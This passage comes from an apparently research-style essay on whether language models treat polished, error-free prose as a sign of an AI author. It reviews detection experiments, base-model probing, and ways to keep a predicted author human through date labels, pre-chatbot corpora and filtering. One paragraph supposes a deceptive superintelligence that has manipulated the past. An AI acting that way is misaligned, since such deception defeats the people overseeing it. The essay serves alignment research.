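The effect on a predictor depends on who adds the typos. In the invented case from earlier, 30 percent of human pages and 90 percent of AI pages are flawless, and a third of all pages are AI-written. The table shows what happens if a third of the people who would have published a flawless page add a mistake to it.

| Who adds typos | Flawless human pages | Flawless AI pages | Likelihood ratio for a flawless page | Chance of AI if flawless | Chance of AI if there is a mistake |
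|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 90% | 3 | 60% | 7% |
| Human writers only | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 69% | 6% |
| Human writers and publishers of AI text | 20% | 60% | 3 | 60% | 20% |
| Publishers of AI text only | 30% | 60% | 2 | 50% | 22% |

The belief that clean prose comes from AI becomes more accurate if human writers respond to it by adding typos and AI doesn't. People then write fewer of the flawless pages, AI writes a larger share of them, and readers have more reason to suspect the careful writers who still publish clean prose.

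If publishers of AI text add typos at the same rate, the likelihood ratio for a flawless page stays at 3, because both groups lose the same fraction of their flawless pages. But a mistake becomes weaker evidence of a human author, since human pages are now only twice as likely as AI pages to contain one, down from 7 times. Typos are easy to add, so they would probably stop being good evidence soon after many readers began to trust them.

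Deliberate typos would also raise the limit on how strongly polish can indicate an AI author. The likelihood ratio can be at most 1/s, where s is the share of human texts by people who write as cleanly as an AI. If s is one in ten and half of those writers start adding mistakes, the maximum rises from 10 to 20. The change would be smaller in newspapers and journals, where a copy editor would remove the typos, and larger in posts, messages and personal newsletters, where few people have an editor.

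## Tests of whether models infer an AI author

Current chatbots can usually tell whether an AI wrote a passage, which chatbots from 2023 could not. When asked for reasons, they often cite tidy structure and generic wording, and occasionally a lack of mistakes. But almost all of this evidence comes from asking a model directly who wrote a text. A predictive model isn't asked, so it would have to guess unprompted and let the guess change the words it predicts. No test so far has measured how much polish contributes to this effect.

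### From one sample to thousands of verdicts

The GPT-3.5 article described earlier, which the model attributed to "an AI writer", contained a kind of unprompted guess. Hubinger and colleagues took this to mean that the model was predicting an AI author at least by the end of the sample. But even a repeatable result would not show whether the topic, the bland style, the clean spelling or the habits of GPT-3.5 itself led to the attribution.

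Later researchers mostly asked models directly whether a text was AI-written, which makes the answers easy to score. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, took 1,000 human texts from a public collection and had each of 15 models write a matching text for each one. The prompts typically asked for 150 to 300 words. The same 15 models then judged all 16,000 texts and explained each verdict. The last column of the table divides the share of AI texts that each group flagged by the share of human texts it flagged.

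| Models doing the judging | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of an "AI" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-3.5 | 17% | 13.0% | 52.0% | 1.3 |
| 2024–25, such as GPT-4o | 57% | 36.5% | 60.5% | 1.6 |
| 2026, such as GPT-5.5 | 91% | 3.6% | 93.7% | 25 |

If 24 percent of pages are AI-written, a page that the oldest group of models classifies as AI-written has only a 29 percent chance of being so, compared with 89 percent for the newest group. The oldest models classified nearly every text as human. In a closer look at 140 of the texts, GPT-3.5 classified all of them as human, while GPT-5.5 classified all of them correctly.

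Because the human texts were public, newer models may have seen them in training and recognized them. Desai and colleagues checked for this in their own tests, using 200 stories that people published or models generated after the judging models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percent lower than on older fiction, so memory explains little of the models' success. They also found the same rise across 72 models, with accuracy at judging who wrote the prose going from 55 percent for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75 percent for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. One member of the team works for Pangram, a detector company that also gave the project credits, but Pangram has no obvious interest in showing that chatbots can match its product.

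Models do not seem to rely on recognizing their own habits to detect AI text. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the 2026 models were right 91.3 percent of the time on datasets that used their own texts and 91.5 percent on those that used each other's. The newest judges missed more of the texts by 2026 models (13 percent) than of those by earlier models (6 to 7 percent).

These good results do not extend to short, casual messages. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German group-chat messages on topics that students had also written about, and cut every message to 25 words. For some messages, the models had the student's other messages to imitate. Four commercial models, including the two that had written the messages, each identified at most 16 percent of the AI messages as AI-written. GPT-5.4 recognized at most 7 percent of its own.

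Yet when the models also gave a confidence rating, Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked the AI messages above the human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Its ratings contained useful information about the author, even though it answered "human" almost every time. Polish should be the best evidence of an AI author in this kind of writing, so high scores on essays and news may be a poor guide to how well models identify the authors of such messages.

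### Why newer models do better

*AI Has an Eye for AI*, a June 2026 blog post by n8programs, uses a simple experiment to argue that models improved because their training data now contains a lot of AI text. This explanation would support the worry about predictive models, which depends on a model learning from such text how AI authors write. Pangram paid for the model use, and its chief executive suggested the idea.

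The test used 50 human passages and 50 AI versions of such passages. Each model had to answer in one word and, where possible, without reasoning first. GPT-4 was right 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Models from spring and summer 2025 scored between 62 and 71 percent, and by early 2026 both the GPT and Claude series had passed 90 percent.

n8programs then showed the models labeled examples before each question. With four human and four AI passages to learn from, GPT-4 rose from 52 to 85 percent. Scores with examples barely changed from about GPT-5.1 onward, until GPT-5.5 reached 99 percent. So GPT-4 could tell the two kinds of text apart once it had seen which was which, and n8programs concludes that it had lacked exposure to AI text rather than intelligence.

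With only 100 passages, chance can easily move a score by five points, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-4's gain of 33 points is far too large to be due to chance. A harder set of 1,526 passages, built from ones that had fooled another model twice, gave a similar result. Without examples or reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9 percent. With eight examples of each kind, they scored 96.2 and 93.8 percent, which narrowed the gap between them from 13.9 points to 2.4.

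General ability must still account for some of the improvement. Even with examples, GPT-4 remained 14 points behind GPT-5.5, and weaker models may not be able to use examples at all. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites one study in which labeled examples let a language model outperform purpose-built detectors and another that found no significant benefit for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Desai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy and general capability across 61 models. That correlation cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of exposure to AI text, because newer models are both more capable and trained on a web with more AI text.

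Reasoning before answering seems to matter less than seeing examples. On n8programs' harder set, letting GPT-5.5 reason added a few points, far fewer than showing it examples did. In Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning-Aware AIGC Detection via Alignment and Reinforcement*, the reasoning model o3 averaged 87.3 percent over five collections of text and GPT-4o averaged 48.8 percent, but QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, scored only 61.4 percent.

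Post-training is harder to rule out. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus scored 55 percent on n8programs' first test, and Qwen3.6 Plus, released two months later, scored 83 percent. The web cannot have changed enough in two months to explain the 28-point jump. Alibaba may have used a much newer training corpus, but it may also have changed its post-training.

Laubrock trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 on the same 20,000 example conversations in every version of the experiment. One version added 1,994 news texts, each correctly labelled as written by a human or an AI. The added texts improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made it generally rate human-written chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than those an AI had written. A developer could therefore change how a model answers this question with very little data, regardless of how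 much of the web is AI-written.

The chat result also suggests caution about GPT-4's gain from examples. Properties that mark AI text in one collection can mark human text in another, so examples from the same collection as the questions may teach a model that collection's quirks rather than what AI text is like in general.

Models could also have learned about AI writing from people's descriptions of it. By 2026, the web had many guides to spotting AI text, and a model could use them to answer a question about authorship even if its corpus contained little AI text. But it would need real examples to learn in detail how such a text continues. If newer models' scores come mainly from guides, they are weak evidence of how the models predict text.

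The best evidence that exposure to AI text itself matters comes from Desai and colleagues' test of whether models could name the specific model that wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from 24 models released in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 64 percent of the older models' texts and for only one of 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. General ability cannot explain this pattern, because each judge had the same ability when judging both groups of texts. The older models' writing, and labeled samples of it, have had more time to accumulate on the web.

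Desai and colleagues call exposure to AI-written text a plausible factor in all their results. They cite an estimate that AI wrote 31.1 percent of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026. Exposure probably explains a good part of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much by comparing two models of the same size and design, with identical post-training, one trained on text from before ChatGPT and the other on recent text.

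### The reasons models give

Yuan and colleagues searched the models' explanations for words referring to particular features of a text. GPT-4o mentioned structure in 91.4 percent of its explanations when it correctly identified AI text, but in only 33.3 percent when it mistook AI text for human. All four models that made both kinds of judgment also mentioned generic or abstract language more often when they correctly identified AI text. Specific detail tended to mislead the models. Mixtral, an older open model, mentioned detail or evidence in 65.6 percent of its explanations when it mistook AI text for human, and in 40.0 percent when it was right.

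A word search counts both praise and complaints about specific detail, so "lacks specific examples" is counted as a mention of it. This probably explains why GPT-5.5 mentioned detail in 91.7 percent of its explanations for correctly identifying texts as AI-written.

On grammar, the results are thin. Yuan and colleagues defined a category for fluency and polish, with search terms such as "polished", "smooth" and "grammatically", but reported frequencies only for four other categories. Individual explanations point both ways:

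- GPT-5.5, judging its own explanation of the ideal gas law, called the text highly polished and listed the lack of mistakes among its reasons for saying "machine".
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the absence of awkward phrasing as a reason to call a text by GPT-5.5 human.
- Claude Fable 5.2, in Desai and colleagues' tests, correctly decided that a person had written the prose of a fable about a lantern. It named ungrammatical slips, such as "mistook greatness with size", as decisive.

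Yuan and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which models treated polished grammar as reliable evidence of AI authorship, although it is weak evidence. In another study, from 2025, models tended to attribute high-quality text to the GPT and Claude families regardless of who wrote it. This is close to the inference Hubinger and colleagues feared, though quality is broader than polish.

Smaller models may instead take fluent prose as a sign of a human author. Wang and colleagues say that models such as Llama 3.1 8B systematically mistake fluent AI text for human writing. But a model that labels almost everything "human" would make the same mistake regardless of fluency, and the scores they report do not distinguish between these explanations.

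A model's explanation may not reveal what produced its verdict. Yuan and colleagues warn that a model may invent its reasons afterward. When Desai and colleagues compared different models' explanations of the same text, the models mostly cited the same evidence but agreed less on which piece had decided the verdict. A model could cite structure while relying on vocabulary, or rely on clean spelling without mentioning it.

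### Rewriting the same text

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's explanation by changing a text and checking whether the model's verdict changes. Kucharski did this on a small scale with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Can AI spot AI-written stories?*. GPT-5.5 wrote ten stories of under 400 words, and Claude gave five estimates of how likely each story was to be AI-written. Based on the median estimates, Claude judged all ten to be AI-written and ten stories by Kucharski to be human-written.

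Kucharski then asked GPT-5.5 to improve the ten human stories while keeping their meaning, tone and events. Claude now strongly flagged five of them as AI-written. The most noticeable change was odd imagery. For example, GPT-5.5 changed a "draught clutching at my ankles" to a "draught worrying my ankles". Both phrases are grammatical, so correctness does not distinguish the original from the rewrite.

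GPT-5.5 had also edited the other five stories, and Claude still judged them human. If AI editing were enough to suggest an AI author, more of the verdicts should have changed. Claude also identified all ten stories that GPT-5.5 wrote itself, although the prompt had asked for "naturalistic imperfection". This is further evidence that Claude was not judging by polish alone. But ten stories by one person are too few to estimate how often editing changes a verdict, and Kucharski did not count the mistakes in the originals. Kucharski also doubts Claude's probabilities, because it repeatedly gave 85 and 92 percent.

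A model can flag a rewritten story as AI prose and still recognize that a human had the ideas. Desai and colleagues asked separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. For texts in which a human had the ideas and an AI wrote or revised the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 identified AI prose 81 percent of the time and human ideas 99 percent of the time. Some of those texts had been only lightly edited. In one version, the AI changed a median of 2 percent of the words, so it is not surprising that the model missed the AI prose in about a fifth of all the texts.

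A predictor that kept the same distinction could continue an AI-polished draft with a human's ideas in an AI's wording.

### What base models can tell

The models in all of these tests are post-trained, but the argument about prediction applies best to base models. Laubrock compared six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. Laubrock gave each model a German text, then asked whether a human ("Mensch") or an AI ("KI") had written it. Comparing the probabilities of the two words shows how strongly a model prefers one answer, even when it would always choose the same word.

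Laubrock also trained simple classifiers to identify the author from the models' internal states while they processed the prompt. The study reports a measure called d′, which converts to the AUC used earlier:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. After conversion, typical results were as follows.

| German texts | Classifier on internal states | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
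|---|---|---|---|
| 300 chat messages | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 103 newspaper segments | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 238 textbook summaries | above 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The internal states contained enough information to distinguish human from AI authors well, but the models' answers reflected almost none of it. Values below 0.5 mean the models rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average in all six model families, although the effect varied a lot with the model, the text and the wording of the question.

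Some of the base models' answers barely depended on the text. OLMo 2 labeled 89 percent of the chat messages as AI with one order of the two options and none with the other. A poor answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks the information. Laubrock found a similar gap with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Several base models did badly when asked whether these were true, although a classifier could read the truth from their internal states almost perfectly. Post-training fixed those answers, so it does not always make answers worse.

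Laubrock compared 34 properties of the chat messages with the models' preferences. Most post-trained models took long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of an AI, but the AI in these chats had used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students. The models seem to have made mistakes by applying a stereotype of AI text as formal, much as some models applied stereotypes when Lee asked them to match exam answers to writers of different ages.

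Perfect capitalization, which the students had named as typical of AI, hardly distinguished the two kinds of message, and the models hardly used it. This is the most direct evidence so far on how models treat a feature of polish, and it suggests that they rely more on formality than on correctness. But 25 words give a writer few chances to make a mistake, and these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

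Laubrock also tested whether models use a prior, by stating in the prompt that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts in the study were AI-written. Going from 20 to 80 percent changes the odds of an AI author from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's odds should become 16 times as high for every text. The base models' odds changed by less than that, and most post-trained models' odds changed by more. A model may therefore depart from Bayes' rule in how it uses the prior as well as in how it interprets the text. However, a base model could respond weakly to a share stated in a prompt and still make good use of a frequency learned from billions of pages.

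The internal classifiers' high scores do not prove that the models inferred what kind of author wrote the text. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.89 on the chat messages, higher than the classifier that used internal states. A model has to represent a text's words to process it, so the internal classifier could have identified the author from the words alone.

If the models had a general internal marker for AI authorship, a classifier trained on one kind of text should also work on another. In the Gemma and Qwen models, classifiers trained on newspaper segments tended to rate human-written chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than the messages an AI wrote. The argument about predictive models could still hold without a general marker, since a model could learn separately what AI news and AI chat look like. But it would then be less likely to infer an AI author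 in a new genre from what it had learned in a familiar one.

### Answering a question and acting on a guess

Polish changes what a predictive model writes only if the model takes clean prose as a sign of an AI author and then continues the text as that author would. Tests in which models judge whether an AI wrote a text cover only the first step, and they don't show whether a model makes that inference without being asked.

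A model can fail such a test and still adjust its predictions to suit the likely author. Andreas's small encyclopedia model kept each article consistent with one type of author without ever seeing the types labeled. Similarly, a base model that cannot answer "human or AI?" may still continue a chatbot's essay in a chatbot's style, because it was trained to continue text rather than to answer that question.

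Conversely, a chatbot may correctly say that a careful human wrote a passage but still continue it in its usual voice. The continuation would then read like an AI's because of post-training, not because the passage was polished.

Desai and colleagues have some evidence on the second step. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the names of 565 Reddit accounts and asked for two comments in the style of each. The model later attributed at least one imitation to the right account for 45 percent of the accounts it knew well and could recognize from real comments. It did so for none of the accounts it neither knew nor recognized. Knowing an author well enough to recognize them therefore seems to help a model write like them, at least by its own judgment. But the researchers told the model whom to imitate, so they didn't test whether it would infer the author from a text and adopt the style without being asked.

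The experiment suggested earlier is still missing. It would give a base model a clean and an error-filled version of the same opening, with the same vocabulary and sentence patterns in both. Researchers would also need two continuations of the opening, one by the original author and one by an AI. They could then measure the probability the model assigns to each continuation after each version. This method doesn't require questioning the model or using a detector to judge its output.

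The formula from the first section shows what to expect. Let w be the probability that the model gives to an AI author after reading the opening. If each continuation is far more probable from its own kind of author, then approximately

p(AI continuation) / p(human continuation) = [w / (1 − w)] × K

where K depends on the two continuations. If K is the same for both versions of the opening, dividing the result for the clean version by the result for the version with errors removes it. The prior share drops out as well, because it is also the same for both versions. What remains is

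likelihood ratio of a clean text / likelihood ratio of a text with errors

In the earlier invented example, a clean page was 3 times as likely from an AI as from a human, and a page with a mistake was one-seventh as likely. A model that had learned those rates would give a result of 21, while one that ignored mistakes would give 1.

K may not stay exactly the same, because people who make mistakes at the start of a text usually keep making them. A model may therefore assign a lower probability to a clean human continuation after an opening full of typos, even if it has no concept of an AI author. Researchers could measure this effect by running the same test on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT. Any shift in that model cannot come from chatbot prose in the training data, so they could subtract it (on a log scale) from the shift in a current model. The openings should also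 cover several genres, since typos might affect a model's predictions in a forum post but not in a research paper.

Laubrock's work shows that outsiders can run tests like this on open base models of moderate size. With the strongest commercial systems, outsiders can usually use only the post-trained version and often cannot see the probabilities it gives to text it did not write. The developers could run the same tests on their own base models, and they also know how much AI text was in the training data.

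## Using dates and cleaned data to keep the predicted author human

Even if a model treats polish as a sign of an AI author, its developer can lower the probability the model gives to an AI author before considering polish. Developers can label training text with its date, train only on text from before chatbots, or remove AI text from the corpus. Each method can make AI authors rare enough that polish alone should not lead the model to predict one. But some false dates or AI text go undetected, so a request for work beyond human ability can still lead the model to predict an AI author.

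### Labels for date and source

Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking each training text with its true date and web address, in a fixed format that opens with a special token. The model then learns how text from 2015 differs from text from 2025, including how often each comes from an AI. To make the model predict a human author, a user starts the prompt with a label in the same format, giving an early date and a suitable site.

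The labels would go at random points in the text, not only at the start. A developer could then give the model an unlabeled text, add the label's opening token and read off the probability of each date. Before using a prompt, the developer could check it this way for clues that point to the wrong year.

Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to never deliberately mislabeling training text, because false labels could train a model to rely less on labels in general. A label applied under that commitment is also more credible than the words "March 2015" at the top of a page, which anyone can type. A false date in a user's prompt should do no harm, provided the model predicts only what would appear in its training data.

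Developers have labeled training text since at least 2019, when Salesforce trained a model called CTRL on text that began with codes for its source or type. More recently, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested whether labels speed up training. It put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training. The last 10 percent used unlabeled text, because models that had seen only labeled text did worse without labels.

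Web addresses seem to be especially useful. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tests that an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a similar speed-up from finer quality scores, but no further gain from combining them with web addresses.

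Developers therefore have a commercial reason to label sources, but perhaps not dates. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put labels before every training text. The paper lists labels for content type, language, domain and source, but not date. The best evidence for date labels comes from *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), which found that putting the time before a text helped a model memorize facts that hold only for a certain period. None of these experiments tested whether a label changes the model's prediction of who wrote the text.

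### Finding dates that developers can trust

Bestvater and colleagues found a publication date in the code of only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in a typical crawl.

The date a crawler collected a page is easier to get. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, used FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages in which every document has a crawl date. They point out that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. But it cannot date from 2025, and only the latest possible date matters for keeping out chatbot text. The archive records the crawl date, so a site owner cannot backdate it. However, an old page first crawled in 2024 gets a late label, which wastes some human text.

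For books and journals, the dates come from library catalogs instead, and these can be misleading. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a corpus meant to cover 1700 to 1913, mostly from Harvard's library collections. Yet their model had information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act. They traced this to a journal or similar series that the catalog dated by its first year, so volumes published decades later passed the date filter.

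### How much protection an early date gives

Suppose that 1 percent of the texts with a pre-2022 label have the wrong date, and that AI wrote 35 percent of those. The 35 percent is Bestvater and colleagues' figure for dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, so the example assumes that every wrong label hides a recent page. AI then wrote 0.35 percent of all texts with an early label, and the odds of an AI author start at

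0.0035 / 0.9965 ≈ 1 to 285

By the highest earlier estimate, an AI is 26 times as likely as a human to write 500 words without a spelling mistake, which raises the odds of an AI author to 26 to 285, a probability of about 8 percent. If an AI is instead 1,000 times as likely as a human to write the text, because few people could have produced its content, the odds become 1,000 to 285, a probability of about 78 percent.

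The table repeats the calculation for other error rates. It also includes the ratio of 2.1, which accounts for some people spelling better than others and is more realistic than 26 for polish. The top row uses Visokay and colleagues' 24 percent as the prior share.

| Early labels that are wrong | Likelihood ratio 2.1 | Likelihood ratio 26 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date label | 40% | 89% | 99.7% |
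| 5% | 4% | 32% | 95% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 8% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.9% | 26% |

With 1 percent of labels wrong, an AI becomes the likelier author only when the ratio passes 285. Polish could raise the ratio that far only if fewer than one human text in 285 were as clean as an AI's. An early date therefore offsets polish even when the labels are fairly unreliable. But it does not offset content beyond human ability, even with labels ten times as accurate, which raise the threshold only to about 2,850.

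### Text that contradicts its date

The calculation assumes that every early label is equally likely to be wrong, but the text can reveal a false date. If a page with a 2019 label discusses ChatGPT, the label must be wrong. The odds of an AI author are then 35 to 65 before considering polish. Polish, with a ratio of 2.1, raises the probability to 53 percent, compared with 0.7 percent when nothing contradicts the label.

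Weaker clues to a text's date also matter. If a text contains a product name that is 50 times as common in recent text as in text from before 2022, the chance that its early date label is wrong rises from 1 percent to 34 percent. The chance of an AI author then becomes 22 percent with a ratio of 2.1 for polish, and 78 percent with a ratio of 26. The product name has this effect even if it isn't a marker of AI style, because it makes a recent date more likely and recent text is often AI-written.

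Conditioning on a past date limits what users can ask for, since most people want help with current problems. If a user dates a prompt 2019 and asks for a guide to software from 2026, the prompt contradicts itself. The method works best for questions that someone could have answered at the stated date.

Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning a model on a nuclear war in 2020, which would have set back AI development. If the model's training data runs to 2022, it contains plenty of evidence that no such war took place. The model could then treat the text as fiction, or as a sign that a deceptive superintelligence had manipulated the past. The second explanation would bring back the kind of author the user was trying to avoid.

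### Whether models follow a date

Without a date label, a model tends to treat the present as roughly the end of its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gave 13 models prompts of the form "In [year] there" and looked at the tense of the words they predicted next. The implied present year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of each model's training data. Given an undated prompt, a new model therefore probably predicts an AI author about as often as AI text appears on the recent web, and a date label has to override that.

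Several teams have tested whether models can answer as if it were an earlier date, mostly to find out whether a model can "forecast" events in its training data without using what it learned about them. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told three models, including GPT-4o, to answer as if their knowledge ended on a given date. When a question asked directly about something that had since changed, such as who the US president was, the models gave the older answer about 82.5 percent of the time. With words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok", they succeeded about 70 percent of the time.

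The models did much worse when the later event affected the answer only indirectly. For example, someone asked in 2018 when the Tokyo Olympics would take place would have said 2020, because nobody knew that a pandemic would delay them until 2021. On questions like this, the models gave the answer that fitted the earlier date only 19.2 percent of the time. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved on such results with prompts that have the model recall relevant knowledge before it answers, with the largest gains on these indirect questions.

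It is unclear whether reasoning models are better at ignoring later knowledge. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 70 to 72 percent of the indirect questions correctly, compared with 13 to 15 percent for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. But in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models were worse at pretending not to know the outcomes of forecasting questions. Across nine models and 477 questions, an instruction to ignore later knowledge left a 52 percent gap in performance between pretended and real ignorance.

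The tests probably gave different results because they measure different things. The Olympics question offered two answers, and a model can work out which one a person in 2018 would have given. In a forecasting test, a model has to be wrong about as often as someone who does not know the outcome, and careful reasoning helps little with that. Li and colleagues also found that later knowledge affected the answers even when the written reasoning never mentioned it.

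These failures could undermine dated conditioning. If a model writing as someone in 2019 mentions a fact from 2024, it is more likely to continue as a recent author, possibly an AI. However, the models in these tests saw the date only in an instruction. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* suggests that missing dates in the training data may be one reason for the failures, so a model trained on text labeled with dates might do better.

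A model can match the date of a text closely and still write less like a person from that period than a model that misses the date by decades. *Chronologic* (2026) measures how well models represent the past, with separate scores for matching a date and for human authenticity. The modern model Kimi K3 was off by an average of 6.6 years, while the base version of talkie, trained only on text from before 1931, was off by 30.2 years. But talkie scored higher for human authenticity, with 32.6 to Kimi K3's 24.0.

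Hubinger and colleagues tested more directly whether a model treats a date as credible. They gave text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, excerpts from newspaper articles with various dates and asked whether the articles were authentic. The model often classified the same article as authentic with an earlier date but inauthentic with a date after 2022, even when nothing in the text hinted at the year. A date later than the training data can therefore make a model less likely to treat the whole document as authentic.

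The model's judgments were erratic, though. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York dated July. An early date avoids the main problem, because real articles from 2015 are common in training data. But the snow report shows that this model missed obvious contradictions. Newer models probably detect more of them, which would make a false early date less convincing as models improve.

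### Training only on older text

A developer who trains a model only on text from before ChatGPT does not need labels. The training data contains no chatbot prose from which the model could learn to associate polish with AI. The machine-written text in it would be mostly clumsy spam, so the model should treat clean prose as evidence of a human author.

Hubinger and colleagues see another advantage in training only on older data. It replaces the floor described earlier, today's probability that a superintelligent AI exists, with the probability a model would have assigned back then. A current model with an early date in its prompt was still trained on text about recent AI systems, so the date may not lower its estimate as far.

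Researchers in finance and history have built most of these models, because they need predictions free of hindsight. Yan and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and each took about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger ones, called PIT, on web text in chronological order and saved a version after each year's text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained theirs on books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931, and Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on their corpus ending in 1913.

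The table compares them on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of predicting how an everyday scene continues, where guessing scores 25 percent. For the yearly models, it gives the 2024 version's score. Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google without such a cutoff, scores 76 percent.

| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Training corpus | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 36% |
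| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 50% |
| DatedGPT | Each year, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per model | 53% |
| PIT-4B | Each year, 2013–2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 72% |

Leaving out the last few years of text seems to reduce general ability only slightly, at least in small models. After post-training, Yan and colleagues' 2013 model averaged 39.4 percent on seven tests, and their 2024 model averaged 41.8 percent.

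On another set of seven tests, PIT-4B averages 58.1 percent and Gemma-3-4B averages 69.2 percent. This version of PIT-4B was trained on text up to the end of 2024, so missing recent years cannot explain much of the gap. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of it to scale. The gap also varies by test. The two models are about a point apart on everyday physical reasoning, but on easy school science questions PIT-4B scores 54 percent and Gemma 82 percent.

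A cutoff a century back weakens a model more than a later one. Levine and colleagues compared talkie, their model trained on pre-1931 text, with a model of the same design trained on modern web text with the same amount of computing. Talkie did worse on average, although leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. It came close to the modern model on language understanding and numeracy. The team's pre-1931 models could write only one-line programs or make small changes to example programs, even when given code examples to learn from.

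Some of the loss comes from poor copies of the old texts. Scanning software often garbles old print, and Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30 percent as efficiently from scanned text as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Scanning errors would also distort what a model learns about mistakes as a sign of a human author, because no human author made them.

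Modern tests also make historical models look worse than they are. Luo and colleagues rewrote some HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66 to 54 percent.

The loss of knowledge is harder to make up for. A model with a 2021 cutoff has no information about later chatbots or research. That would be a serious handicap in alignment research, Hubinger and colleagues' main example, because the training data would leave out the systems researchers most want to align. They suggest gathering a dataset now that is rich enough to stay useful for training models well into the future. It would still lack anything people write after it is gathered.

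*TiMoE* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps later knowledge available. The method divides a model into parts trained on different periods and switches off any part trained on text from after the date in the question. On questions whose answers depend on the date, its best versions were about 3 percent more accurate than ordinary models of similar size. Unlike adding a date label, switching parts off does not depend on how much the stated date affects the model's predictions.

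### How later text gets into old corpora

Keeping later text out of a historical model's training data is difficult. Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's data for anachronisms, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still got in. They say this can happen when a modern document is given too early a date, or when an old book contains a later editor's introduction or footnotes.

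In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on 12,262 Chinese books that were supposed to predate 1840. The first corpus, dated by a common rule of thumb, had effectively ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century material. Liu dated and cleaned the books again, but a separate check still found later material. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this material.

A historical model's failure to answer questions about events after its cutoff is only weak evidence that its training corpus is clean. Luo and colleagues asked historical models about such events, and at most 0.9 percent of the answers showed any real knowledge. But even the best of these models gave a fully correct answer for only 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff, so it could have been trained on text about many later events without being able to recall them.

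Tests can also suggest a leak where there is none. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked whether the US economy had grown quickly in that quarter. Some models that could not have learned most of the answers in training still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, because their predictions reflected general expectations about different periods.

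Post-training can bring AI habits into a model even when its corpus contains no chatbot text. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during post-training, and an early version wrote in lists afterward, as chatbots often do. Kelly and colleagues removed references to later events from modern instruction data, but that kind of filter can leave a modern style in place.

Yan's and Luo's teams went further by allowing answers in their instruction data to contain only words from an old source text, plus common words such as "the". This rules out most AI vocabulary, but an AI model still helped write or choose much of the material, so the answers may still arrange those words in ways typical of AI writing.

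### Removing AI text from the corpus

Developers can keep recent text in the training data if they remove the AI-written part. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the remaining data would include a great deal about AI systems but none of their output. A model trained on it might then learn that AI text never appears in its training data, and so never predict an AI author, however impressive the text it is asked to produce.

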